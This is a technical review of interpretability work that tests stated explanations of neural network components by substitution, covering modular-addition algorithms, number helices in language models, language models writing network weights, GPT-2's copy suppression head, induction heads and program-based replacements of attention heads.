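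|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the first factor is near zero, so this frequency contributes almost nothing and the other frequencies have to make up for it.

Several of the substitutions above would probably give the same result for either algorithm. Both end with a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), so both need the same ten output directions. Removing those directions should severely damage performance, while keeping only those directions should do little harm. Replacing a Pizza network's scores with plain cosines might even improve its loss, because the cosines would be at full strength where the network's own signal is weak.

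The formula's fit to the activations better distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. In an ideal Pizza network, a single term in cos(w(a + b)) can explain at most 8/π², or 81%, of the variance along the matching direction, because the factor multiplying it varies. Nanda and colleagues measured between 93% and 98% along their ten directions, which favours the Clock for their main network. This doesn't settle which algorithm other networks use, even those with the same task and nearly the same design. Researchers have also disagreed about networks trained on group multiplication, a generalisation of this task.

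### Helices in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in three language models that nobody had trained specifically for addition: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, on which the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a circle alone won't do. Their hypothesis is that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines circles with a straight line:

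activation for a = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

For example, a period of 10 tracks a number's last digit, and a period of 2 tracks whether it is odd or even. The matrix C turns the list's nine entries into a full activation vector. The form of the list comes from the hypothesis, but Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted C by regression after compressing the activations to 100 dimensions, which gives 900 fitted numbers for each layer. This replacement is therefore much less handwritten than it looks from the formula.

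The test is a form of activation patching. For example, the model receives "12 + 7", and the researchers overwrite the residual stream at the first number with the helix's prediction for 40. They then measure how much the score for the answer 47 rises, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, using only sums that the model gets right. They compare the helix with the real activation for 40, that activation reduced to the nine directions in which activations vary most (the principal components), and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the best layer for each.

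| Task | Real activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real activation and beats the principal components, even though those are computed directly from the real activation. Holding out test data makes no meaningful difference. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order is a useful control because it has just as many free parameters, and it has no such effect. On three of the other tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components, and on division it only ties with the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark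 conclude that the models may represent numbers with additional structure for those tasks. On "a modulo 2" the helix does better than the real activation, another improvement that can't count as a closer match.

The score measures only how much the model's score for the right answer rises, so it would miss side effects on other answers. It also concerns how the model represents a number rather than how it adds.

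To study the addition itself, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the last position in the prompt, where the model produces the answer. A helix for a + b fits the activations there well, and at some layers its nine terms do better in patching than 27 principal components. In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, seems to bring the two numbers to this position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the helix for a + b "compelling evidence" for the Clock. That seems too strong, because if a model represents all numbers as helices, any method of adding, including a lookup table, could leave a helix for the sum. The Clock and the Pizza differ in how they combine the two inputs, and patching in the finished sum doesn't test that step. Kantamneni and Tegmark do also model attention heads,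 MLP outputs and individual neurons with helices. They cite a competing account by Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in which specific neurons carry out a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

### Language models that write weights

In November 2026, handwritten networks became much easier to produce. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks without training them. They call this weight-space programming, a term that also covers reading and editing the weights of existing networks.

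In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original experiment. A network of the same design had scored only 25 after reinforcement learning, although Goworek and colleagues suspect that this baseline was badly tuned.

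Astra's Breakout network resembles the curve work by Cammarata and colleagues, but it doesn't test an explanation of a trained network. The curve program expressed a hypothesis about neurons that already existed in InceptionV1, so one could check it against them. Astra worked from the game's rules and source code, and its network shows one way to play Breakout.

The hand-written networks don't look like trained ones. In the original Breakout network, only 815 weights are not zero, and the weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, so that layer's units act as on/off switches. A network trained by reinforcement learning uses nearly all its weights, and half of them are below 0.08 in absolute value. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to turn one of Astra's Breakout networks back into Python without running the network. In that network, two units track the direction of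 the ball, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. This is a perfect score for a replacement test on a whole network, but it was possible because the network was a program to begin with.

Astra's written networks are much weaker on tasks for which no simple program exists. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same design gives 97%. Written networks can still be useful when general knowledge is enough to make reasonable predictions. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, Alvi and Arróyave (2026) had language models write networks that ranked alloys by strength or hardness better than simple textbook descriptors, with no measurements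 to learn from. They had less success with reading and editing trained networks.

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could read weights, by training networks on three new games and showing it only the weights. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it correctly found nine holes in a three-by-three grid, some of them dangerous. But it incorrectly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. The rules are harder to find than the layout, which is visible in the first layer because each weight there belongs to a known square of the board. A person can also see the layout in a simple heatmap. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Liu and Yang (2026) found that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

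Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, shows how a reader's expectations can lead to a misreading of weights. Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, after changing the order of the categories. The model correctly found that the four vehicle outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order and so described three of them as four-legged animals. It also mistook a network trained on satellite images for a classifier of animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog". These were mostly single runs without tools, but they illustrate how someone can find real structure in the weights and attach the wrong meaning to it, a mistake that a replacement test ought to catch.

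A larger study suggests that success depends mainly on whether the weights were constructed or learned. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra 1,461 problems in building, changing and analysing small networks. Astra could write analysis programs but not train anything, and it could run a network at most 50 times. It solved all 478 problems that used weights constructed by a program, including the problems that involved reading those weights. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on learned weights. The gap is closing quickly, though. The newer Astra 6.2 solved 29 of 30 problems drawn from the tasks where Astra had done worst, while Astra solved 13 of them.

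Two of these tasks involve replacing neurons with something simpler. The neurons are ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, so a linear map can replace a unit exactly if its input is never negative. In one task, Astra noticed that about 110 of the 128 units in each of two classifiers had no negative weights or biases and received features that were never negative. Replacing those units with a linear map was therefore correct for every possible photograph, and Astra passed all 70 problems. In the other task, it made the same replacement without checking that the inputs were never negative. It tested the result on artificial images it had made, which didn't reveal the error, and the network then failed on real photographs. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani put the ReLUs back in one of the failed networks, the loss of accuracy disappeared.

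Successfully editing a trained network doesn't identify its mechanism, because edits of very different sizes can produce similar gains. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra search three times for changes that would make the same small language model better at mathematics. One search changed 1,023 weights and raised accuracy by 29 points. Another changed nearly two million weights in the same layer and raised it by 27.

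There is also direct evidence that training can fail to find solutions that can be written directly. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models wrote networks that could play new levels of unpublished games. The same architectures failed when trained from scratch, and a single standard step of reinforcement learning removed most of a written network's success. A network that learned to play such a game would probably do it differently from these written ones.

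## How much of one attention head can a stated rule account for?

The most detailed test of a rule for a single attention head concerns L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the probability of words the model is about to repeat. McDougall and colleagues wanted a rule that would hold across all the ordinary web text GPT-2 learned from, not just on one narrow task like modular addition.

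### Copy suppression

They call the head's behaviour copy suppression and describe it in three steps. In "All's fair in love and war", the position to look at is "and", where the model has to predict the next word:

1. The earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the sentence.
2. The head attends from "and" back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the score for "love".

This leaves "war" as the top prediction. Without the head, GPT-2 small continues with "love and love".

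McDougall and colleagues first looked for these steps in real text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, an earlier token was among the model's ten most confident predictions, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. This is encouraging, but it covers only predictions that the head affects strongly.

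They also examined the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". For 95.7% of the vocabulary, if the model were predicting a given token, the head would attend to that same token. This match was much weaker when they used the token's representation as an input in place of its representation as a prediction. That suggests the head isn't simply matching similar vectors, which was a possibility because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to predict them.

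These calculations apply the head's weights to one token at a time, without any context, so they show what the weights would do in a situation that never occurs in a real sentence.

### Deleting everything the rule leaves out

In their main test, which uses real text, McDougall and colleagues take the head's actual output and delete whatever isn't copy suppression, rather than building the output from scratch. They call this procedure copy suppression-preserving ablation.

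A head's output at a given position is a sum of vectors, one from each source token, weighted by attention. The procedure restricts this sum in two ways. One restriction applies to what the head writes. Every token has an unembedding direction, which is the direction in the residual stream that raises the token's score in the final prediction. If r is the vector from a source token and u is that token's unembedding direction, scaled to length one, then

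kept part = min(0, r · u) u

Suppose u is (1, 0) and r is (−3, 1). The procedure keeps (−3, 0), which lowers the token's score, and deletes (0, 1). If r were (2, 1), the procedure would keep nothing, because the head would be raising the score. The procedure also deletes anything else the head writes about other words.

The other restriction limits which source tokens the head can take information from. The researchers measure how strongly the model already predicts each source token by reading the residual stream just before the head as if it were the model's final output, a technique called the logit lens. They keep the vectors from the top 5% of source tokens and replace the others with their average. In a text with 200 earlier tokens, they would keep ten. In the "love and war" sentence, they keep the vector from "love" because the model strongly predicts that word at "and".

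They compared the results with mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the prediction, and used KL divergence to calculate the effect explained:

| Restriction | Effect explained |
| --- | --- |
| On attention only | 95.2% |
| On outputs only | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Both, on the 1% of predictions where ablating the head changes most | 88.1% |

The two restrictions leave shortfalls of 4.8% and 18.9% when applied separately. Together they leave 23.1%, slightly less than the sum of 23.7%. So most of the rule's shortfall comes from what the head writes.

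Part of the reason is probably that the head also suppresses related words. When it attends to "keley", the last piece of "Berkeley", the token it suppresses most is the whole word "Berkeley". In 42% of the pairs of positions that McDougall and colleagues examined, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the source token, such as a plural, a differently capitalised form or a word with the same root. The output restriction keeps only the source token's own direction, so it loses some of the suppression of related words. A rule about families of words would fit the head better than the stated rule.

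### What the 76.9% leaves to the trained weights

The restriction behind the 95.2% for attention only determines which source tokens may contribute, so it is not a nearly complete explanation of where the head attends. The trained queries and keys still determine how much weight each of those tokens gets, and the trained values and output matrix determine how far each score falls. The replacement is therefore partial, because the rule specifies only which tokens can contribute and the sign of their effect.

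The stricter test described earlier, which computed the attention from the model's predictions alone, recovered 25%, or 61% after fitting. It left the head's outputs unrestricted, so these figures should be compared with 95.2%, not 76.9%, and they are much lower. We know which tokens the head's useful output comes from, but we know much less about how the head computes its attention weights.

McDougall and colleagues write that they don't explain precisely when the head suppresses a word or how strongly. When they reduced the head's query to the direction of the predicted token, its attention to the important tokens often dropped a lot, so some other part of the query matters too. They don't know what that part represents. The keys are also more complicated than in the rule. Replacing a token's key input with a version based only on the token itself lowered attention by a median of 0.09,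 in cases where attention averaged 0.21.

The team found the problem with the query late. According to the project's companion post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they had long been convinced that the predicted token's direction was the main input, because they had only run experiments that made it look that way. The weights-based result of 95.7% fits this belief. It shows that the direction is enough to steer the head when nothing else is present, but only the intervention could test whether the head relies mainly on that direction in real text.

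The post also describes how they developed the ablation. They tried a version on web text, looked for cases that seemed like copy suppression but that the ablation failed to preserve, and adjusted it, repeating this until it captured everything that looked like copy suppression to them. This is a sensible way to find out what a head does, but the 76.9% is the result for the final version, and a test fixed in advance might have given a lower figure.

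### Predictions about other experiments

The team could check a consequence of the rule separately. If the head suppresses only what earlier layers predict, removing the source of the prediction should also stop the suppression.

McDougall and colleagues tested this on sentences about two people, such as John and Mary, that break off just as Mary is giving something to someone, so the next word should be "John". In GPT-2 small, three heads do most of the copying of "John" to the output, while L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, slightly suppress it. When the researchers ablated the three copying heads, later heads made up for some of the damage, an example of self-repair. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this self-repair, just by suppressing "John" less than before.

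A related experiment replaced only the input that the suppressing heads receive from the copying heads, using activations from other sentences. L10H7 then gave "John" just 0.08 more attention than "Mary", and L11H10 gave it 0.0006 more. This is good evidence that the copying heads control the suppression, as the rule predicts. But here too, the direction of the predicted name carried only part of the signal, and the rest of the copying heads' output mattered slightly more in directing L10H7's attention to "John".

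*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule against a rival explanation from Ortu and colleagues, who had studied prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 usually repeats the false answer. Strengthening heads L10H7 and L11H10 makes it give the true answer more often, so Ortu and colleagues described these heads as helping the model recall facts by suppressing false statements.

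Campregher and colleagues reproduced the effect. GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts, and on 5,032 after they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by five. When they put the true answer in the prompt instead, the share of true answers fell below 90% with the attention multiplied by five and below 70% with it multiplied by ten. The heads seem to suppress repetition whether or not the repeated statement is true, as the copy suppression rule implies. If they suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have done little harm.

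Even the improvement on false prompts depended a lot on copying. With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time when that answer appeared in the subject's name, but only 23% of the time when it didn't. So strengthening these heads mostly lets the model output another word, which it may well copy from elsewhere in the prompt.

The study supports the direction of the rule but doesn't test the 76.9% figure, because Campregher and colleagues amplified the heads and didn't repeat the preserving ablation. They also found that the heads' contribution depends on the kind of answer, such as a place or a language. The rule doesn't include the kind of answer, so it can't account for that variation unless the model's earlier predictions vary in the same way.

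It is less clear how far the rule applies to other models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for heads that suppress a repeated name in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, by replacing each head's output in turn with its average. Each model had such a head, but that head's average attention to the repeated name ranged from 0.34 to 0.93 across the models. This shows that similar heads exist elsewhere, but not that they follow the same rule. The GPT-2 study found no other head as clean as L10H7 when it restricted outputs to the unembedding directions, and *All's Fair in Love and Love* suggests that suppression heads in larger models also use other directions.

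### The textbook account of induction heads

L10H7 also suppresses the continuation of repeated random sequences more than any other head in GPT-2 small does. It therefore counteracts induction heads, which are probably the best-known attention heads in language models.

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the head attends to B and raises its probability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by running a model on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help there, so a head that predicts the repeated part must be using the earlier copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if it puts an average of more than 0.3 of its attention on the right token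 in this test. By that measure, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters have 13 to 15 induction heads.

A test like this identifies what a head does but not how. The usual explanation involves two heads in different layers. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose a text has mentioned Mr. Dursley and now breaks off after "Mrs. Durs":

1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head copies information about "urs" to the position of "ley".
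2. At the second "urs", the induction head's query looks for a position that came after "urs". The key at "ley" matches, because it contains the copied information.
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the output.

The explanation is simple enough to test piece by piece. If it is correct, the induction head's query should depend only on the current token, its keys only on the previous-token head's output, and its values only on the token at each position.

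### The simple account recovers 35%

Redwood Research tested these claims with causal scrubbing, which replaces whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. The model had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads, and one in the first layer looked like a previous-token head.

The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to be useful. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and replacing the two induction heads' outputs with their outputs on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The scores below are the share of this 0.053 increase that each version of the hypothesis avoids. They are a form of effect explained, with resampling ablation as the baseline.

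| Version of the hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Include the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Use a hand-specified pattern for three heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
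| 5. Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account is right about the main parts. The previous-token head supplies most of what the keys need, and the values come mostly from the tokens themselves. But with all three claims enforced, the model lost about two thirds of the benefit of its induction heads. The result didn't surprise the researchers, and when they asked some people who had written about induction heads to guess the figure, the guesses were roughly right. These specialists already knew that the account was an outline, but a reader who has seen induction heads only in a three-step summary could easily take it for the whole mechanism.

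The table also shows why the parts of a hypothesis must be tested together as well as separately. In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the simple account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. This makes sense if a good prediction needs the query, the key and the value all to work, so that each fault reduces the remaining score by some proportion. Three claims that each scored 80% would then score about 51% together.

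### What the refinements added

The first refinement gave the largest gain, 27 points. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes that token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads can adapt to this change. The refinement therefore lets the effects of all the first-layer heads through, but takes their attention patterns from the unrelated text. This keeps each head's typical effect and removes any response of its attention to the current text.

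The second refinement let the queries and keys use the current token and the two before it. A longer match is better evidence that a pattern is repeating, as in the "Dursley" example, where both "D" and "urs" match. This refinement added 14 points, so the rule "find the last time this token appeared" is too simple even for a two-layer model.

For the third version, the researchers stopped restricting the previous-token head and three first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. The score rose to 91%, but Redwood Research weren't satisfied because the gain came mainly from making the hypothesis less specific. A hypothesis that restricted nothing would score 100%.

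The fourth version gives the three copy-seeking heads the hand-specified pattern described earlier, in which each position attends only to itself, but only where these heads feed the queries. The queries scored 97% with this rule and 98% with no restriction on those heads, even though comparing attention patterns would suggest that the rule is badly wrong. The heads can spread their attention over every earlier "Democratic" in an article, but attending to another "Democratic" gives the same output as attending to the current one, because the first layer receives only token embeddings and the values in this model contain no information about position.

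The total still fell to 86%, because this version again restricted the previous-token head in the keys. That head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, it tends to skip them and attend from "ve" to "I". It also behaves differently after "a" and "an", after several kinds of quotation mark, and when the current token is "to" or a full stop. The fifth version uses this list to sort positions into typical and atypical ones, and lets the head's attention come from another text only if the position there is of the same type. This recovered three more points. The researchers call the two-way split "clearly somewhat wrong", since "to" and "a" affect the head differently.

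The final hypothesis gives a loss of about 0.166, compared with about 0.194 for the simple account and 0.160 for the intact model. Some of that improvement comes from using the score to guide each revision. The percentages are also lower when the researchers score the model on all tokens rather than only those that favour induction. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later refined the explanation again, using a method that tests which paths through a network carry a behaviour.

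Redwood Research left the induction heads' weights as trained. It changed the inputs to the queries, keys and values, but did not replace the step that compares a query with a key. The 89% therefore supports a claim about which information the heads use. Testing the claim that they look for matching tokens would require replacing the learned attention pattern with a hand-written matching rule.

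## Can short programs stand in for many attention heads at once?

Hayes and colleagues replace the whole learned attention pattern of each head with a short Python program written by a language model, and they do this for hundreds of heads in the same run. McDougall and colleagues had studied one head closely before they tested their rule on it. Nobody has studied most of the heads that Hayes and colleagues replace, so the case for the programs depends almost entirely on scores and controls.

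### From attention samples to a Python function

The four models are GPT-2 small and BERT-base, with 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B, with 704, and Llama-3B, with 672. BERT reads text in both directions, while the other three can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. The procedure is the same for every head:

1. The researchers run the model on texts from TinyStories, a collection of very simple short stories, and record the head's attention patterns.
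2. They keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, which gives the strength of attention between pairs of tokens in several sentences.
3. A language model reads the prompt and writes a function that takes a sentence and returns a complete attention pattern. The function can use standard Python libraries for arithmetic and for analysing grammar.
4. The researchers score the function by its overlap with the real patterns (intersection over union). A function that doesn't run scores zero.
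5. The language model receives the examples on which its function did best and worst, and revises it once. The researchers keep whichever version scores higher on held-out sentences.

One of the prompts is about a head in GPT-2's first layer. In the prompt's first example sentence, "everywhere" has nearly all of its attention weight on itself, "said" has 0.975 and the full stop has 0.968. The obvious rule is that every token attends to itself, and a program for that rule only has to return a table with ones on the diagonal.

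In *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier project, Hayes, Andreas and Li give an equally simple program for heads that attend to the next token. It fills a table with zeros, puts a one in each row at the column for the next token, and makes the first and last tokens attend to the first token. Of the four models, only BERT could have such a head, since the others can't attend to later tokens. Another of their programs parses the sentence and divides attention equally between words that depend on each other.

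The whole library cost about $150 in API fees, which covered fewer than 4,000 candidate programs. Hayes and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Current models are much better programmers, so the same method would probably produce better programs today.

Short programs probably won't be able to replace some heads, because the programs receive only the text. GPT-2's copy suppression head attends to whichever earlier word the model is about to predict again, and a short program can't compute what GPT-2 is about to predict. But using only the text also prevents an error in one program from changing the attention patterns that other programs return, even though the error changes the vectors that later heads receive.

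### How closely do the programs match?

After generating the programs, Hayes and colleagues compare each head with all the programs written for its model and choose the one with the highest overlap. They give two sets of averages for these best programs, one in the main text and one in an appendix table, and the two disagree:

| Model | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for that head, appendix |
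| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama-3B | 79% | not given | not given |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The appendix averages seem more reliable because they match the main text's reported gains from choosing the best program, which are 15 points for GPT-2 and 39 for TinyLlama. A program puts about 24% of the attention weight on the wrong tokens when the overlap is 61%, and about 20% when it is 67%.

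In the main text, overlap rises with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that when a model has more heads, each one does a narrower job, which is easier to write as a program. But in the appendix they describe Llama-3B's matches as generally moderate and GPT-2's as high-confidence, which is hard to reconcile with average overlaps of 79% for Llama-3B and 69% for GPT-2. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the trend isn't good evidence that larger models are easier to explain.

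BERT's heads are the hardest to match, and most score low. Some programs also add structure that the heads lack, such as a diagonal line of self-attention for one BERT head. Hayes and colleagues attribute the low scores to BERT's training, in which it fills in missing words using the text on both sides. The left-to-right models also have fewer possible patterns because they can't attend to later tokens.

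The best programs clearly beat three simple baselines: attending to a random token in each row, attending to the same random token in every row, and spreading attention evenly. These don't include the most obvious baseline, a program that attends only to the first token. That comparison matters because a large share of GPT-2's heads are best matched by programs that attend mainly to the first token.

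### The cost in perplexity

Hayes and colleagues then put the programs into the models without retraining anything, so the rest of the network can't adapt to the substitutes. They replace heads in order of their programs' overlap, highest first. With 25% of the heads replaced (36 in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama-3B), the average rise in perplexity is as low as 16%, or about 0.15 in the loss.

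This is a modest drop in performance for so many substitutions, but two features of the test keep it small. The test texts come from TinyStories, as do the texts used to write the programs. The best-fitting heads are also replaced first, so the 16% doesn't apply to a typical quarter of the heads. Many of the first heads replaced are probably attention sinks, which the model may hardly need.

The researchers ran two controls, replacing heads in the same order. For the first, a language model had sorted the programs into six categories, and each head received a random program from a category other than its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads, which is 7 to 14 heads in GPT-2.

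Giving these heads the wrong programs does far more harm than deleting them, so most of the damage comes from the wrong patterns themselves and not from losing what the heads normally do. This is probably because a head contributes little while it attends to the first token. If a program makes it attend to nouns instead, it writes a large and irrelevant vector into the residual stream at every position. The control therefore shows that not every pattern works in these heads, but it doesn't show that the right programs are very good, since a program that always attends to the first token might pass it easily.

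The categories are also less distinct than their names suggest. Hayes and colleagues had planned to check that the average patterns of different categories overlapped by less than 40%, and all three left-to-right models failed this check. Some "wrong" programs may therefore resemble the right ones. That would make the control milder, so the overlap can't explain the large rise in perplexity. But it weakens any claim about what kind of head each category represents.

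Deleting the heads (zero ablation) is the more informative control. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs raise perplexity less than deletion does at every level tested, which is the study's best evidence that the programs capture something useful. But in TinyLlama, they do no better than deletion for the first quarter of its heads.

Part of the programs' advantage in the other two models may come from keeping the trained values. One could measure this by putting the first-token pattern into the same heads. Any further improvement from the programs would have to come from their more specific rules.

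### Do the models still answer questions?

The most ambitious claim, from Hayes and colleagues, is that programs can replace 30 to 40% of the heads without significantly reducing accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover science questions, physical and social common sense, and cause and effect. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

The paper's own deletion control contradicts this conclusion for GPT-2. On these benchmarks, GPT-2 does about as well with the heads deleted as with programs in their place, until roughly half of the heads are deleted or replaced. Its accuracy with 30 to 40% of heads replaced therefore isn't evidence that the programs capture what those heads do.

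In TinyLlama, programs do better than deletion only after about a third of the heads have been replaced, so most of the range in the claim is uninformative there too. Llama-3B is therefore the main support. Hayes and colleagues extend the claim to all four architectures, but they discuss the comparison with deletion only for the three left-to-right models. They acknowledge that programs and deletion are interchangeable for the most removable heads. They also note that accuracy sometimes rises after a few replacements, and suggest this may be a benefit of pruning.

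The benchmarks aren't very sensitive either. Each score comes from 200 questions, so an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and a moderate loss on a single benchmark could go unnoticed. The benchmarks can detect severe damage. When wrong-category programs replace a quarter of the heads, average accuracy over the six benchmarks is 40% for GPT-2 and 37% for the other two models, compared with about 35% for guessing. But in GPT-2, perplexity shows a difference between replacing heads with programs and deleting them from the start, while the benchmarks don't show one until half the heads are replaced or deleted.

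It is more defensible to claim that programs preserve next-word prediction better than deletion does in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, and that many heads in all three models matter little for these questions. Hayes and colleagues say that they haven't fully characterised any model's heads. A substantial fraction of heads have an overlap below 60%, and the researchers blame these for most of the accuracy lost when they replace more of the model.

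### Programs written for other heads

The program that best fits a head was almost always written for a different head, even though the method is meant to explain each head by examining its own attention. A program written for another head had a higher overlap than the head's own program for 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%) and 703 of TinyLlama's 704 (99.9%).

Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. That is probably true, but the programs written for individual heads also matched those heads poorly. In TinyLlama their average overlap was 28%, so they put more than half of the attention weight on the wrong tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly failed to describe the head it was given, and searching through hundreds of programs compensated for this.

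If a program written for one head predicts another head's attention on new sentences, it is a good rule for both. But choosing the best of several hundred candidates makes it easier to find a program that fits well without explaining the head well, a general problem with selecting hypotheses after seeing the results. The search also selects for overlap, which favors programs that match where most of the attention weight goes.

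The scoring probably favours programs that describe a head's default behaviour. For nearly all of Llama-3B's heads, the best-fitting program comes from a small set, but heads that share a type of program can behave quite differently. Many of them attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else. A program can score well on such a head while missing these exceptions, which may be the only times the model needs the head.

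### Replacing neurons with simulated ones

Researchers had already tried to automate replacement tests for neurons, using English descriptions instead of code. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, based on the texts that activated it most. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of a new text, producing simulated activations.

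The most direct way to score a description is to run GPT-2 XL with the simulated activations in place of the real ones. This ablation score equals the effect explained, according to the formula in Bau Lab's notes, with damage measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence and mean ablation as the baseline.

Ablation scoring requires extra runs of the model for every neuron, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Even by this easier measure, most of the descriptions were poor. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, on a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activated the neuron. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, but said most of those neurons weren't very interesting.

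A high correlation turned out to be weak evidence too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences containing words that fitted each description, and the neuron was active on only 64% of them. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The descriptions also covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher scores from GPT-4 didn't have more accurate descriptions.

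The original scores missed such errors because each was based on ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts reveals the mistake. The research organisation EleutherAI makes the same criticism, using the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop" covers all the right cases, but the scoring method doesn't penalise it enough for including wrong ones. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues find a similar weakness in evaluations by human volunteers and paid workers, which typically use only the inputs that activate a neuron most.

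The choice of measure is less of a problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes two basic checks on 18 measures, one for descriptions that miss correct cases and one for descriptions that wrongly include others. Only five measures passed both, including correlation, which Bills and colleagues used, and intersection over union, which Hayes and colleagues use. Even a sound measure can't detect errors on texts that the researcher never tests.

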